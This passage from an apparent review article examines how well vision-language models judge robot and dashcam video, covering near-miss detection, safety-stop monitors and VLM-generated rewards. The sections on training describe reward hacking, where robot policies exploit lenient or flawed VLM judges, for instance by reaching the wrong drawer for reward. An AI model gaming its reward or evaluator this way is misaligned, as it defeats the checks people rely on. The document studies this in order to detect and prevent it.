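A typical rater therefore matched the final rating on up to 77% of the segments, far more than the model did. This figure is somewhat inflated because the raters' own answers helped determine the final rating, and it would be lower if the expert sometimes chose a rating that neither rater had given.

Le Thien and colleagues also built a measure called KIVA that doesn't use a VLM. A network trained on real robot recordings estimates where the robot's joints are in each frame. KIVA then checks whether the parts between them keep their length and whether the motion jumps:

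length error = |estimated length − true length|

If a 30-centimetre forearm appears 36 centimetres long, the error is 6 centimetres. The network makes small mistakes on real robots too, so KIVA divides its errors by the error that only 5% of real clips exceed. The table shows how often KIVA and the best VLM for each type of robot matched the final human rating.

| Robot | Best VLM | KIVA |
|---|---|---|
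| Two-armed | 52.0% | 84.2% |
| Humanoid | 58.8% | 59.1% |
| Single-armed | 74.0% | 59.1% |
| All segments | 58.4% | 73.5% |

KIVA's overall lead comes from the two-armed robots, which seem to account for more than half of the segments. On single-armed robots, the VLM was clearly better. The team also improved KIVA's results by adjusting its cut-offs for humanoids and single-armed robots, using nine human-rated videos of each. With the original cut-offs, KIVA matched people on only 50% of the humanoid segments and 47% of the single-armed ones. Gemma did not match KIVA's overall result even when the team gave it rated example videos.

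The VLMs did much worse at comparing camera views. The best one had an average rank correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings, while a geometric measure that reconstructs the scene in 3D reached 0.75. A laboratory that knows its robot's dimensions and camera positions can often check realism better by calculation than with a VLM.

Each model rated every clip three times, but getting the same answer each time is little reassurance that it is right. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave the same realism rating all three times on 90% of the clips, yet it matched people on only 56.5% of the segments. When it reasoned before answering, it gave the same rating all three times on just 63% of the clips but matched people slightly more often, on 57.4% of the segments.

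KIVA does not check contact and notes that doing so would require a physics simulator. A generated robot could pass its hand through a cup without its arm changing length.

### The right order and generous scores

Developers comparing several systems may care less about single clips. *WMEVAL* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from VLESA's) tested world models that generate video of a scene while a user moves through it. GPT-5.4 scored how well each video matched its scene description. Three people scored the same 126 videos without knowing which system had made them.

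| System | GPT-5.4 judge | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity (the simulator used as a reference) | 0.917 | 0.904 | 0.01 |
| LingBot-World | 0.890 | 0.843 | 0.05 |
| Project Genie | 0.890 | 0.780 | 0.11 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.778 | 0.522 | 0.26 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.732 | 0.505 | 0.23 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.90. The rankings differ only in the order of LingBot-World and Project Genie, which the judge scored almost identically. But a random order of five systems would agree at least this closely one time in 24. Without Unity, which was the reference and should have been easy to put first, a random order of the other four would do so one time in six.

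The judge's scores exceeded human scores most for the worst systems. The best and worst systems were 0.40 points apart in human scores but only 0.19 apart in the judge's. If a developer required a score of 0.7, all five systems would pass using the judge's scores, but only three would pass using human scores. Subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's scores would not solve this, because the right correction ranges from 0.01 to 0.26. Hu and colleagues use the judge's scores only to compare systems.

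Another of their tests is closer to judging an accident. A ball rolls, hits another object and sets off a row of dominoes, and a VLM answers questions about each stage. A human check disagreed with 11.6% of the VLM's judgments. According to the VLM, the full chain happened in 13 of 15 simulator runs but only 3 of 15 videos from Project Genie. The VLM's errors alone are very unlikely to explain a difference that large, but they could easily produce a difference of a few points between two fairly careful robots.

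Models also rate more generously on some questions than on others. In *RoboTrustBench*, three people rated each of 1,260 generated robot videos on the benchmark's 13 criteria. GPT-5.4 rated videos on the same criteria from 20 frames each, and had to cite evidence from the frames before giving a score. The table covers two video generators that were given instructions that didn't match the scene, such as to pick up a cup that wasn't there. People rated a sample of these videos and GPT-5.4 rated the full set, so small differences between their ratings mean little.

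| Criterion | Kling 2.6, people | Kling 2.6, GPT-5.4 | Cosmos 14B, people | Cosmos 14B, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot completes the task | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Robot arm keeps its shape and appearance | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Arm and object interact plausibly | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Video looks realistic | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

GPT-5.4 scored task completion almost exactly as people did, but its realism score was more than twice theirs. It also scored contact between the arm and the object, the criterion closest to rough handling, about 0.2 points higher than people did. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, gave Kling's videos a perfect 1.00 for realism under the same protocol. Both models overrated realism even though they had to cite evidence.

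People also agreed with each other more on task completion than on image quality. Part of the reason, as in the kappa example, is that nearly all of the videos got high marks for image quality, so the ratings varied too little for a correlation to measure agreement well.

*RoboTrustBench* reports that GPT-5.4 agreed relatively well with people on safety risk, but this criterion applies only when the instruction itself is dangerous, such as an order to attack a person. It measures whether the video generator refused or softened the instruction. A video gets the lowest score if the robot carries out the attack and the highest if the robot does nothing harmful. The judge is also given the instruction, which identifies the harm to look for. The agreement suggests that a VLM can recognise a robot swinging a racket at someone, but it doesn't show that the model would detect the robot brushing against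 that person's arm while clearing the table.

### Whose judgment counts

An expert settled the raters' disagreements in *RoboWorM*, so a model that matches the final rating is often matching one person's opinion. That is reasonable for judging whether a gripper looks deformed, but it would be better to publish every rater's answer on whether a robot was too rough, so that users can see which clips raters disagreed about.

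Averages and majority votes also work badly for brief events. Suppose three people watch a clip with a collision that lasts a tenth of a second, and each has a 40% chance of noticing it. If they notice independently, at least two will see the collision only 35% of the time, so a majority vote will usually label the clip safe. At least one will see it 78% of the time. Labeling a clip unsafe whenever anyone flags it would add false alarms, but reviewing the flagged clips in slow motion or with sensor data could remove many of them.

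Dropping the clips that people disagree about, as ASIMOV-2.0 does, makes the labels more consistent. It probably also removes many of the hardest cases, so a model may score higher on the remaining clips than it would on those it meets in actual use.

The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of raters. "Was this safe?" can mean "Could this have injured someone?" or "Would you feel safe standing there?" A gentle touch on the shoulder is acceptable under the power and force limits for industrial robots, but it may alarm the person touched. An experienced worker may feel relaxed beside an arm that moves fast enough to break a wrist. We can largely determine the risk of injury from physical measurements, but we have to ask people whether they would feel safe, and the most relevant people are those who will work or live with the robot.

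Answers to the second question may also depend on a person's experience with robots and on how close strangers usually stand in their country. An average over raters from several countries could then be a distance that suits none of them. A VLM trained to match that average would have the same problem, even if its agreement score were high. The *RoboWorM*, *WMEVAL* and *RoboTrustBench* comparisons do not address this, because their raters judged what a video showed, not how they would feel beside the robot.

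Few published studies seem to compare VLMs with trained safety assessors, and none seems to have done so on robot video. The raters in *ManiTaskGen* labelled task success, and the reviewers in *SafeStage* applied a safety condition that someone else had written for each task. A professional assessor would also have to decide which conditions matter, how likely an injury is and how bad it could be. An 85% match with ordinary raters on whether a desk is tidy is little evidence that a VLM would agree with an assessor on those judgements.

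## Near misses in footage from roads, workplaces and shared spaces

Traffic researchers have recorded far more real near misses than roboticists have. In a US study called SHRP 2, people drove as usual in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. An *Overview* of the study reports about 35 million miles of driving and more than a million hours of video. That was too much to watch, so a dozen programs searched the data from 5.5 million trips for possible crashes and near-crashes, and people checked the results. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, or about one near-crash every 13,000 miles. The program that looked for sudden braking had the highest share of valid finds.

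The number of near-crashes depends heavily on how they are defined. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, reports roughly 10 to 15 near-crashes for every crash, while SHRP 2 has fewer than two. NHTSA counts any contact that measurably transfers energy as a crash, even at very low speed, and any situation that requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre as a near-crash. Whether a manoeuvre is "rapid" is partly a matter of judgment, and a near-crash causes no damage that could be measured.

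### Time to collision and its limits

Engineers can also define a close call by calculation. The starting point, in FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008), a manual from the US highway agency, is a conflict: two vehicles are on a collision course and one has to take evasive action. Time to collision (TTC) is how long they have left if both keep their speed and path:

TTC = distance / closing speed

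Two cars that are 10 metres apart and closing at 5 metres per second have a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. If one brakes so that they are closing at 2 metres per second when the gap is 6 metres, the TTC rises to 3 seconds. Engineers take the lowest TTC in an encounter and compare it with a threshold.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is useful when two road users' paths cross. It is the time between the first leaving a spot and the second reaching it. If a cyclist leaves the middle of a junction at 4.0 seconds and a car reaches it at 5.2 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds.

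Software can calculate both measures from tracked positions without a VLM, but neither is enough to identify danger. Kittelson's *Breaking Down Video-Based Conflict Monitoring* points out that a pedestrian who waits for a car to pass and then crosses, legally and safely, can still produce a PET below the common two-second threshold. The consultancy concludes that a person always has to review the results. *Multi-View Phase-Aware Pedestrian-Vehicle Incident Reasoning Framework with Vision-Language Models* (Zhen, Yang and Yang, 2025) objects that TTC and PET reduce an encounter to one extreme value. A driver who saw a pedestrian early and slowed gently may have the same lowest TTC as one who looked up late and braked hard. A VLM might help tell such cases apart once the software has found them.

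Some video systems use a much weaker definition of a near miss. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a classifier estimates the probability that a dashcam clip shows a crash. Above 0.5 the clip counts as a crash, and between 0.4 and 0.5 it counts as a near miss. But that probability reflects the classifier's uncertainty and doesn't directly measure how close the vehicles came. A real crash filmed through a dirty windscreen could score 0.45 and be counted as a near miss. A clear view of two cars narrowly missing each other should score close to zero, because no crash happened. A classifier that was better at recognising crashes would therefore find fewer near misses.

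### SeeUnsafe: good at crashes, poor at near misses

SeeUnsafe, from January 2025, was an early attempt to sort traffic video with a VLM. In *When Language and Vision Meet Road Safety*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 249 scenes of pedestrians and vehicles from a Toyota dataset that they describe as real-world, using the overhead camera with the best view of each scene. The set contains 106 collisions, 104 normal scenes and only 39 near misses, so the mix is very different from ordinary traffic.

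The system splits nine evenly spaced frames from the video into three groups of three. Other software outlines the people and cars, and GPT-4o labels each group as normal, near miss or collision. The video gets the most severe label rather than the most common one, so two normals and one near miss count as a near miss.

SeeUnsafe was right on 76% of the scenes, compared with 71% for GPT-4o given all nine frames at once and a simpler prompt. The outlines did not raise accuracy, but they let the system point out who was involved. It picked both the right car and the right pedestrian in 70 of 136 videos. In 48 of the 136, the outlining software had failed to track at least one of them.

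Despite the 76% result, SeeUnsafe missed almost all of the near misses. It recognised 2 of the 13 at night and about 9% of those in daylight. The published figures imply that it correctly identified about 95% of collisions and 82% of normal scenes, so its balanced accuracy was roughly 63%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the confusion between near misses and collisions partly to views that a single camera cannot show. The frame sampling probably mattered at least as much. The near-miss videos averaged 77 seconds, so the nine frames were almost nine seconds apart. A later frame may still show a car stopped against a pedestrian after a collision, but after a near miss both have usually moved on. The prompt told GPT-4o that near misses often involve abrupt changes in speed or direction, which frames that far apart cannot show. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a VLM would perform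 with frames that captured the event.

### What training on dashcam video changes

In *VLM-AutoDrive*, Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave their models much denser video. They cut about 10,000 human-labelled, 40-second dashcam recordings from the company Nexar into clips of four to six seconds. A model had to classify each clip as normal driving, a near-collision or a collision. The test had 66 clips of each kind, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

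The team tested two open models, Cosmos-Reason1 and NVILA, before and after training. Cosmos-Reason1 is an NVIDIA model for physical reasoning that newer versions have since replaced, and NVILA is a general video model.

| Model | Collisions caught | Near-collisions caught | Normal clips recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1, untrained | 0% | 8% | 98% | 35% |
| Cosmos-Reason1, trained | 55% | 83% | 94% | 77% |
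| NVILA, untrained | 0% | 50% | 67% | 39% |
| NVILA, trained | 70% | 92% | 97% | 86% |

The paper reports that untrained Cosmos-Reason1 caught 0.75% of near-collisions, but this looks like a misprint because the paper's other figures fit 5 of 66, or about 8%.

Before training, neither model recognised any collisions. After training, both did better on near-collisions than on collisions, perhaps because the original recordings included about nine times as many near-collisions. Training on the clips in their natural proportions left the model unable to detect collisions, so Bhat and colleagues had to repeat the rare clips many times during training.

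Accuracy rose with frame rate, from 41% for models trained at 1 frame per second to 66% at 15 and 76% at 30. For near-collisions, F1 rose from 3% to 63% and then 76%. Many of these events are visible for less than half a second, so sampling one frame per second often misses them. In the earlier tests of brief events, untrained models stopped improving at about five frames per second. The models here may have been able to use the extra frames because they were trained on video at the higher rates.

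The best Cosmos-Reason1 version was right 77% of the time when it answered directly, but 63% of the time when it reasoned step by step first. Bhat and colleagues think the drop came from having too little reasoning data for training.

These scores may somewhat overstate performance on new footage. The team describes dividing the clips, rather than the original recordings, between training and test sets. Clips from the same recording overlap, so a model may have been tested on parts of scenes it had trained on. The labels are also better suited to logging near misses than to warning of them, because a clip that ends just before a near-collision is labelled as normal driving, even though a driver would want the alarm then.

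### Sensing trouble without explaining it

Larger general models are much more likely to report danger on the road. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips in DashBench, a benchmark released in November. Around half of the clips show collisions, and the rest range from near misses to events that are odd but safe.

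OpenAI's o3 drafted a description of each event from three frames and the event's category, and three people corrected it. The tested models received 16 frames. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, checked whether each answer matched the corrected description in its event, cause, road users and timing. Its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human ones on a sample of 100 answers per tested model, with an average kappa of 0.96.

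| Model | Reported something unusual or dangerous | Explained it correctly | Mentioned it when asked only to describe the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 47% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72% | 26% | 17% |

DashBench, like HomeSafe-Bench, has no uneventful clips, so the 98% is not evidence that GPT-5 can tell dangerous traffic from routine traffic. GPT-5 may flag most traffic, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on the dashcam clips in PaSBench-Video.

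GPT-5 correctly explained fewer than half of the events that it reported. Models overlooked the hazard, described nonexistent vehicles, or called an actual collision a near miss. A company using these models to log close calls would therefore record some crashes as near misses.

Missing frames explain only a little of this. For 823 clips in which the event took up less than half of the video, Manalu and colleagues drew all 16 frames from the event itself. GPT-5's share of correct explanations rose from 47% to 51%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 38% to 45%. But GPT-5 did slightly worse on the question "What is unusual?", possibly because the frames no longer showed the normal driving before and after the event.

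Seven models trained specifically on driving data did even worse than the general ones. The best averaged 10% across the five prompts, compared with 35% for GPT-5. FailBench found a similar weakness in judges trained on robot failures. The panel contains no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model, so current systems may explain more of these events correctly.

*AUTOPILOT VQA* (Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than DashBench to isolating near misses. People answered 28 questions about each of its more than 600 dashcam clips. About 27% of the clips show direct collisions, 11% near misses, 17% hazards that someone avoided in good time, and 27% no incident. Separating near misses from hazards avoided early is useful because a driver who slows down well before a crossing has done nothing wrong.

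In a public competition on these clips, the best of 59 teams scored 66%. The score weights every question equally, so recognising rain counts as much as recognising a near miss. Damodharan and colleagues suspect that most errors concern causes and interactions, but they published no separate score for near misses. Such a score would be imprecise because there are only about 66 near-miss clips.

### People near machines

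Tests on footage from factories, warehouses and building sites are much rarer. No public benchmark seems to pair real near misses between forklifts and workers with similar scenes in which nothing goes wrong. The factory accidents in PaSBench-Video are computer-generated and have no safe counterparts. Employers may well have suitable recordings, but they have little reason to publish video of their staff in danger.

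The traffic measures should transfer fairly well to forklifts. A fixed camera above a flat floor can supply the positions and speeds needed to calculate time to collision (TTC). For example, a forklift 6 metres from a worker and closing at 3 metres per second has a TTC of 2 seconds. But someone guiding a load into place may stand in the forklift's path on purpose, so warehouse footage would need human review for the same reason that junction footage does.

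Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, tested whether small VLMs could judge danger from how near people are to a robot in a shared space. They hand-labelled 1,243 still images from a mobile robot's camera, using four risk levels based on the distances people normally keep from each other. "High" means a collision or discomfort is unavoidable unless the robot acts at once, and "minimum" means no risk. The labels are not based on measured distances.

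Three open models with two to four billion parameters chose a level for each image. The table shows their results before training, averaged over three prompts.

| Model | Accuracy | High-danger images caught |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 30% | 3% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 29% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28% | 40% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. A program that always answered "moderate", the most common label, would score 33% and beat all three. Training on 200 further images barely changed the overall scores. One version of Qwen, given the most detailed prompt and some training, identified 79% of the high-danger images, but with very low precision, and it did badly on the other levels.

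Rudas and Kuzmenko also had the models draw a box around the person, and compared it with the correct box:

overlap score = area shared by both boxes / total area that the boxes cover

A perfect match scores 1. On high-danger images, Qwen's boxes averaged 0.49 when it gave the right danger level and 0.46 when it missed the danger, so how well it located the person was only weakly related to how well it judged the danger. Qwen may have relied on something else, such as how crowded the picture looked. A correct label is therefore poor evidence that the model found the person at risk. SeeUnsafe's grounding step at least lets a reviewer catch this kind of error by checking whom the system picked out.

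Still images also don't show closing speed, which TTC requires along with distance. A person two metres away looks much the same whether the gap to the robot is closing or growing. These results may therefore be weak evidence of how larger models perform with video, although GPT-5.5 also misjudged distances badly in the real indoor recordings used to check TouchSafeBench.

### From cars to robot arms

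A delivery robot in a corridor is much like a slow car, in that it has a rigid body, follows a fairly predictable path and shouldn't touch anyone. Time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) therefore apply to it, with adjusted thresholds.

Traffic measures such as time-to-collision (TTC) work badly for a robot arm, whose job is to touch things. TTC falls to zero every time the gripper picks up a cup, so the software would need to know which contacts the task allows. The distances are also far smaller than on a road. An arm half a metre from a shelf and approaching at 0.25 metres per second has a TTC of 2 seconds, so a traffic threshold would flag almost every reach. A threshold of 0.2 seconds would trigger the alarm at 5 centimetres, where a 5-centimetre error in estimating the distance is as large as the gap itself. The same error hardly matters between two cars 10 metres apart.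 The nearest part of the arm may also be an elbow that the camera cannot see.

The SHRP 2 search method may transfer to robots better than the traffic thresholds do. A robot already records its own speed, so a simple program could find every sudden stop and pass those few seconds of video to a VLM or a person. This would catch close calls in which the robot reacted, but not those in which it didn't, such as when an arm passes within a millimetre of a wine glass without slowing down. Finding those cases would still require a camera or a precise model of the scene.

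## What happens when the verdicts are acted on

Most benchmarks score verdicts that no robot acts on. A verdict used to stop a robot also has to arrive in time, and verdicts used to train one have to stay reliable even though training tends to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Stopping a robot in time

HD-Guard, the monitor that Pu and colleagues built alongside HomeSafe-Bench, pairs a fast VLM with a slow one. The fast model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, labels each frame green, yellow or red. Red means an accident is happening or a collision is less than half a second away, and the robot stops immediately. When a frame is labeled yellow, the last few frames go to the slower, larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, which reasons about what the objects are and what could go wrong. Meanwhile, the fast model keeps labeling frames and can still stop the robot.

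Yellow is very common because the prompt applies it to any robot that is holding an object or within 50 centimetres of one. A robot clearing a table would trigger the larger model almost continuously.

HD-Guard, which adds a second model to a fast one, took 3.10 seconds on average to respond and had a safety score of 24.9. The fast model alone took 3.07 seconds and scored 18.0, while Qwen3-Omni, a single larger model, took 6.25 seconds and scored 19.4. The second model therefore improved the verdicts and added only 0.03 seconds, but three seconds is still a long delay. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 3.1 metres before it began to brake. If braking took one second and the robot needed half a second of margin, the danger would have to be recognisable 4.6 seconds ahead.

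HomeSafe-Bench sets its deadline 0.2 seconds before the point of no return. To meet it, HD-Guard has to work from a frame at least 3.3 seconds before that point. In the clip of frozen food and hot oil, the danger begins only 0.4 seconds before the point of no return, so no monitor with HD-Guard's delay could stop that robot in time by reacting to visible danger. Annotators' initial placements of the deadline differed by 0.62 seconds on average, which is small compared with the delay.

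Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard's alerts tend to come early, by an average of 2.39 seconds, and that this offsets the delay. But the delay averages 3.1 seconds, so alerts would still be 0.71 seconds late on average. Individual alerts can be further off. If one alert is 4.78 seconds early and another is exactly on time, they are 2.39 seconds early on average. After a 3.1-second delay, the first arrives 1.68 seconds too soon and the second 3.1 seconds too late.

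The offset also works only because every clip in the benchmark contains a hazard, which makes an unjustified early alarm look like foresight.

In one case study, a robot is heading for a chair. At 2.1 seconds, the fast model gives a red alert because it expects a collision within half a second. The alert is early because the model misjudges the time left, and the point of no return comes only at 4.4 seconds. The 2.1 seconds cannot include the average delay, which is 3.1 seconds. With that delay added, the robot would stop at 5.2 seconds, after the point of no return.

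In the clip of the sealed container and the microwave, HD-Guard recognised the hazard that GPT-5.1 had missed, but halted the robot 1.9 seconds after the point of no return. Pu and colleagues reply that hazards requiring reasoning to recognise often develop slowly. This is reasonable for a microwave, which needs time to heat its contents, but not for a falling glass.

A detector doesn't have to be this slow. Safe-Guard, the small network trained on recorded hazards, adds only 32 milliseconds to each decision.

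### When accidents are rare

An alarm also has to be right often enough for people to leave the system switched on. This depends heavily on how rare accidents are:

share of alarms that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows a collision, and a monitor catches 80% of collisions but also flags 20% of safe clips. That false alarm rate is realistic, since Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 22.7% of the safe clips from home and security cameras in PaSBench-Video. In 100,000 clips, the monitor would raise 80 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones, so only about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe clips, 80% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

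| False alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 clips | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 44% |

Catching more collisions barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. If a monitor caught all 100 collisions but still flagged 20% of the safe clips, 0.5% of its alarms would be correct.

Someone who sorts footage for human review can accept that most flagged clips show no collision. If each clip lasts 20 seconds, watching all of them takes 556 hours. Watching only the flagged ones takes 111 hours, and a reviewer who recognises every collision in them will find 80 of the 100.

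An emergency stop with the same error rates would be unusable. A robot working continuously would halt for no reason 36 times an hour and avoid a collision about once every seven hours, if the stop came in time. Its owner would soon disable the monitor. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example while the robot is pouring hot water.

More false alarms are tolerable when each one costs as little as Safe-Guard's brief retreats did.

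### Turning a score into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task many times, and a training program makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score, called the reward, has usually come from a person or from hand-written rules, but a VLM can instead generate it from video of each attempt.

Lee and colleagues compared sources of reward on a real robot arm. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 trials after training with each source.

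| Source of reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On Lee and colleagues' benchmark, RoboReward-8B's average error was 0.67 points on a five-point scale, and the Gemini model's was 0.91. This modest difference in accuracy accompanied a large difference in what the robot learned. There were few trials, and the gap between the person and RoboReward-8B on the towel task could be due to chance.

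The team also trained simulated robots with judges of varying quality. The judges' accuracy correlated with the robots' eventual performance (0.83). Judges trained to give partial credit led to better robot performance than a judge trained only to give yes-or-no verdicts.

Many general models are biased towards judging attempts successful, which is especially harmful when their verdicts are used for training, because training reinforces whatever scores well. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a policy trained on nut assembly using only a VLM's scores. The VLM often accepted unfinished attempts, so the policy collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

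Researchers call this reward hacking. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that it was the main way general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as sources of reward. SOLE-R1's own judge usually recognised when the robot had not succeeded, but its scores were sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from. Flat scores are a safer fault than reward hacking because a developer can see that the robot isn't improving. All the judges missed brief events and gave moderate scores to robots that merely brought objects close together or lined them up.

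### Learning to open the wrong drawer

Liang and colleagues trained a real robot with rewards from each of two judges, starting from a policy that succeeded 20% of the time. Success rose to 85% with ROBOMETER and 55% with RoboReward-4B. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, the success rates were 70% with ROBOMETER and 20% with RoboReward-4B.

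ROBOMETER's trouble with wrong objects also affects training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used ROBOMETER to train policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then ran them on a real arm. For comparison, it trained other policies using the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

| Source of reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
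|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| ROBOMETER | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| ROBOMETER, with corrected images | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

ROBOMETER's rewards made the robot succeed more often, but wrong-drawer failures rose by about as much in simulation and nearly tripled on the real arm. RoboReward-8B had the same effect in simulation.

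Checking the judge's overall accuracy beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem either. ROBOMETER scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. In most failures the robot made little progress, which made them easy to recognise and kept the overall figure high.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how this kind of training changes the robot's behaviour:

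new share of attempts ∝ old share × e^(score / β)

The constant β sets how closely the policy has to stick to its original behaviour. ROBOMETER's average score for the original policy was 0.64 on successes, 0.61 on wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 on the other failures. As a rough illustration, if every attempt received the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, close to what happened in simulation. A type of failure can become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace.

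By the same reasoning, a judge that overlooks bumps would give successful attempts the same score whether they were rough or gentle, and training on those scores would make both kinds more common. Luo and colleagues did not test this, but even the best judge in the RoboGrade tests missed about half of the harmful events.

Developers can also use the formula to check the judge before training. They run the original policy for a few hundred attempts, label the failures by type, and see whether the judge scores any type of failure higher than the attempts those failures could replace. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 in a single training run.

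The check's predictions were right in all nine studies, and seven of them came before training. In one cube-stacking arrangement, it predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the share of attempts with that error rose from 20% to 69%. In two arrangements where it predicted no such problem, the error disappeared. The studies cover only two tasks, though, and a developer has to think of a type of failure before checking for it.

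The last row of the table shows a fix. After each simulated attempt, the team put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, rendered the images again and had ROBOMETER score the new images. In these, a robot that had pulled the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. The method needs a simulator during training, but the improvement carried over to the real arm.

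### Filtering recordings

Developers can also use a VLM's scores to select recordings for a robot to imitate. Errors are less dangerous here because the recordings already exist, so training cannot produce new behaviour that exploits the VLM. But a VLM biased towards success will accept failed attempts, and the robot will copy them.

Liang and colleagues had ROBOMETER and several other systems search unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot for the 100 segments most relevant to a task. The other systems often found the right task but picked more failed or clumsy attempts than ROBOMETER did. Averaged over two tasks, policies trained on ROBOMETER's selection succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative. In the RoboGrade experiment, accurate quality scores also produced a gentler robot, at least when recordings were scarce.

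### Training a video model with a small judge

In *ROBOALIGN-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM with eight billion parameters on 10,000 scored videos, then used it as a judge to train a robot world model. The judge gives up to ten points across six criteria, including three points for following the instruction, two for manipulation success and one for realistic contact.

This judge was too slow to score every video during training, so the team distilled it, training a network with 98 million parameters to imitate its scores. The small judge scores about 50 videos per second and cuts the cost of the rewards to less than a tenth.

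As the world model changes, it may start producing videos that the small judge wrongly scores highly. The team therefore regularly has the large judge score a batch of new videos, then updates the small judge to match those scores. This can correct errors that only the small judge makes, but not errors that both judges make.

The trained world model scored 8.52 out of 10, which is 10.1% above the strongest competitor's 7.74. The large judge gave those scores, and the world model had learned from an imitation of that judge, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's errors. An outside VLM and a small blinded human study supported the main ranking, and the model's videos matched real recordings more closely by pixel-level measures. The model is therefore probably better than its competitors, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The experiment doesn't show whether a robot that planned with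 these videos would handle objects more carefully.

### Ranking policies with an unreliable judge

A developer who is choosing between two policies doesn't need every verdict to be right. If a judge accepts a share a of successes and a share b of failures, a policy with a true success rate of s will appear to have

apparent success rate = b + (a − b) × s

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successes and 40% of failures. Two policies that succeed 60% and 50% of the time will then appear to succeed 70% and 65% of the time. The better policy still ranks higher, but the gap halves from 10 percentage points to 5. To detect that gap with reasonable confidence, the developer needs about 700 attempts per policy, compared with about 200 if every verdict were correct. The developer can estimate the judge's two acceptance rates from a hand-labelled sample and use them to estimate each policy's true success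 rate.

This helps explain how the VLM judge in ManiTaskGen could rank three models as people did despite many disagreements on single attempts.

The judge's verdicts can rank policies in the wrong order if the policies fail in different ways. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of real successes, 80% of failures in which the robot takes the wrong object, and 20% of failures in which it drops the object. A policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise takes the wrong object will appear to succeed 85% of the time. One that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise drops the object will appear to succeed only 62% of the time. Running more attempts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

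Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment had a similar result. Policies trained with ROBOMETER's rewards opened the wrong drawer far more often than those trained with the simulator's record, and succeeded no more often. But ROBOMETER's average score rose by 0.137 for the policies trained with its rewards and by only 0.062 for the others. Developers should therefore not use the same judge to train a policy and to compare that policy with others.

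### Handing over to a person

A system could act on a VLM's verdict only when the model is confident, and ask a person otherwise. Chowdhury and Au (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Failure Detection in Robotic Manipulation*, evaluated six VLMs on real robot recordings and proposed such a process. The model judges whether it can complete the task and, if not, pauses and hands over to a human operator. They conclude that well-calibrated models can be trusted to identify when they need help. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

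Some models fall far short of this. In *VISOR*, GPT-4.1 was confident but mostly wrong when it graded robots' work, so it would seldom have asked for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) warns that overconfidence can also make a robot perform worse when a VLM chooses among movements that a policy proposes.

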